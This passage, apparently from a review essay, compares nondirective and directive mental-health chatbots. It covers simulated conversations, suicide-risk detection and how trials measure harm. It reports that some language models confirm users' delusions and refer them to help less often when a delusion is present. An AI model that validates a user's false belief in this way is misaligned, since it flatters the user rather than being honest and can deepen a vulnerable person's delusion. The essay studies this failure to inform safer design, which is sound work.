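A client-centred therapist could object that these chatbots aren't doing what Rogers described. A chatbot that asks how long the flatmates have been plotting has approved the belief that they are, but Rogers wanted therapists to accept clients without approving their beliefs. He also required therapists to be genuine, which rules out agreeing with something they think is false.

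The simulations mostly support this objection. Aquilina and colleagues measured how long each model accepted a user's premises without challenging them. Longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help when the conversation involved a delusion (*r* = −0.44), and slightly more when it did not (*r* = 0.26). Emotional validation showed no such contrast. GPT-5.5 also rarely confirmed delusions and dismissed users' feelings less than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so a model can respond kindly to a user's fear without accepting the delusion behind it.

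*FIGS* (2026), a ten-turn test of sycophancy, uses the same distinction. It scores validation of feelings separately from firmness about facts, because counting all empathy as sycophancy would reward a chatbot for being cold.

But the objection is only a partial defense of the nondirective style. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer referrals to help, whether or not the user had a delusion. Clinical guidance also includes steering the person towards care, which Rogers didn't allow. A chatbot that followed him strictly would neither confirm the plot nor suggest seeing a doctor. Because the users were simulated, we also don't know whether a real person convinced of a plot would hear "You feel they're plotting against you" as agreement.

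Developers also can't rely on a simple prompt to produce the acceptance Rogers had in mind. Aquilina and colleagues tried several ways of making the four weaker models think before replying. Having a model summarise the conversation first made it less likely to direct the user to help (odds ratio 0.61) and seemed to make it confirm delusions more. The user never saw this summary, but a reflective chatbot routinely restates the user's account, which might reinforce its own acceptance in a similar way.

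The best method had the model judge whether the user held a delusional belief and then write itself a recommendation for how to respond. This reduced confirmation of delusions, but one model missed 80% of delusional messages, and another wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. Excessive agreement is not limited to delusions, since psychologists in the Brown University study had also found chatbots too ready to agree.

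### Suicidal risk

A chatbot of either style should be directive when a user is at risk of suicide. A person in immediate danger may not have time for exploration. A very distressed person may also struggle to think of anyone to call, so the chatbot should supply the number of a crisis line. Most chatbots can't send help, so the most useful thing they can do is urge the person to contact someone who can. One of the National Academy of Medicine panellists said that a chatbot's job at this point is to connect the person with another human being, not to replace that connection.

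A chatbot could be directive briefly, giving a crisis contact in a short message and urging the person to use it now, and then go back to listening.

Apps usually switch to a directive style when a detector recognises risk and triggers a fixed message. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues gave MYLO, a strongly nondirective chatbot, two themes for recognising risk of suicide or self-harm. Either one makes it remind the user of a local crisis line. Tessa had a crisis module that keywords could trigger. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a prototype that tells users at the start that it is neither a person nor a crisis service. If it detects risk, it gives crisis contacts or ends the session with instructions.

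A keyword detector may miss someone who says indirectly that they want to die, or interrupt someone who is worried about a friend. Ending the session prevents the chatbot from saying anything harmful afterwards, but a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could experience it as rejection. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, how purpose-built chatbots implement safety is poorly understood.

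The National Academy of Medicine panel credited the general chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini with responding quickly to distress and sharing reliable resources. Diel and colleagues found that language models typically give adequate safety information when asked about suicide, although the models may judge a case to be more or less severe than professionals would.

Aquilina and colleagues simulated longer conversations, which are a harder test. When the user had no delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were directing the user to help in nearly every reply by the time distress became moderate, before any mention of self-harm. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed the user to help at least once during the crisis phase in 66% of conversations, and Qwen3-30B did so in 37%. When the user also had a delusion, these figures fell to 22% and 11%.

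When researchers asked the weaker models to rate distress during the crisis phase, the models detected at least moderate distress in 88% or more of messages, with or without a delusion. Good detection is therefore not enough if the model then writes its own reply. This favours having the program send a fixed message automatically, even in an otherwise generative chatbot.

Stronger models may refer people to help too early. In conversations involving a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 directed users to help in 67% of its replies at the first sign of mild distress. This is sensible if the delusion is dangerous, but a user who is only having a bad week may feel dismissed.

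### What trials record about harm

Chatbot trials record harm in several ways. MYLO's researchers used a survey, while Therabot's staff read the messages. Staff who read messages can see what the chatbot and the user wrote, but not how the user felt the next day. Researchers can ask about that in a survey, but they depend on people answering it.

Researchers can also count people whose symptoms got worse by more than measurement error would explain. The usual threshold, called the reliable change index, is:

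threshold = 1.96 × SD × √[2(1 − *α*)]

Here SD is the standard deviation of the scores and *α* is the questionnaire's reliability, from 0 to 1. In the MYLO study, *α* for the PHQ-9 was 0.86, so the threshold was about one standard deviation, or 5.78 points. Among the 13 people who finished, depression reliably improved in two and worsened in one. The study had no control group.

A threshold that high misses smaller harms, since someone whose score rose by 5 points would count as unchanged. Dropout hides other harms. In the MYLO study, 11 of the 24 people had no final score, and only one of those 11 answered the adverse-event survey.

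It is unclear how many chatbot trials fail to record adverse events. Diel and colleagues reviewed papers about harm but did not count how many trials of benefit had checked for it. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, which covers 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots, found that most were early-stage and based on CBT, so there are few studies in which to look for harm from a nondirective generative chatbot.

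If serious harm is rare, trials of the usual size are too small to show which style is safer, even if they record harm carefully. Suppose one style made 1% of users reliably worse and the other made 2% worse. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
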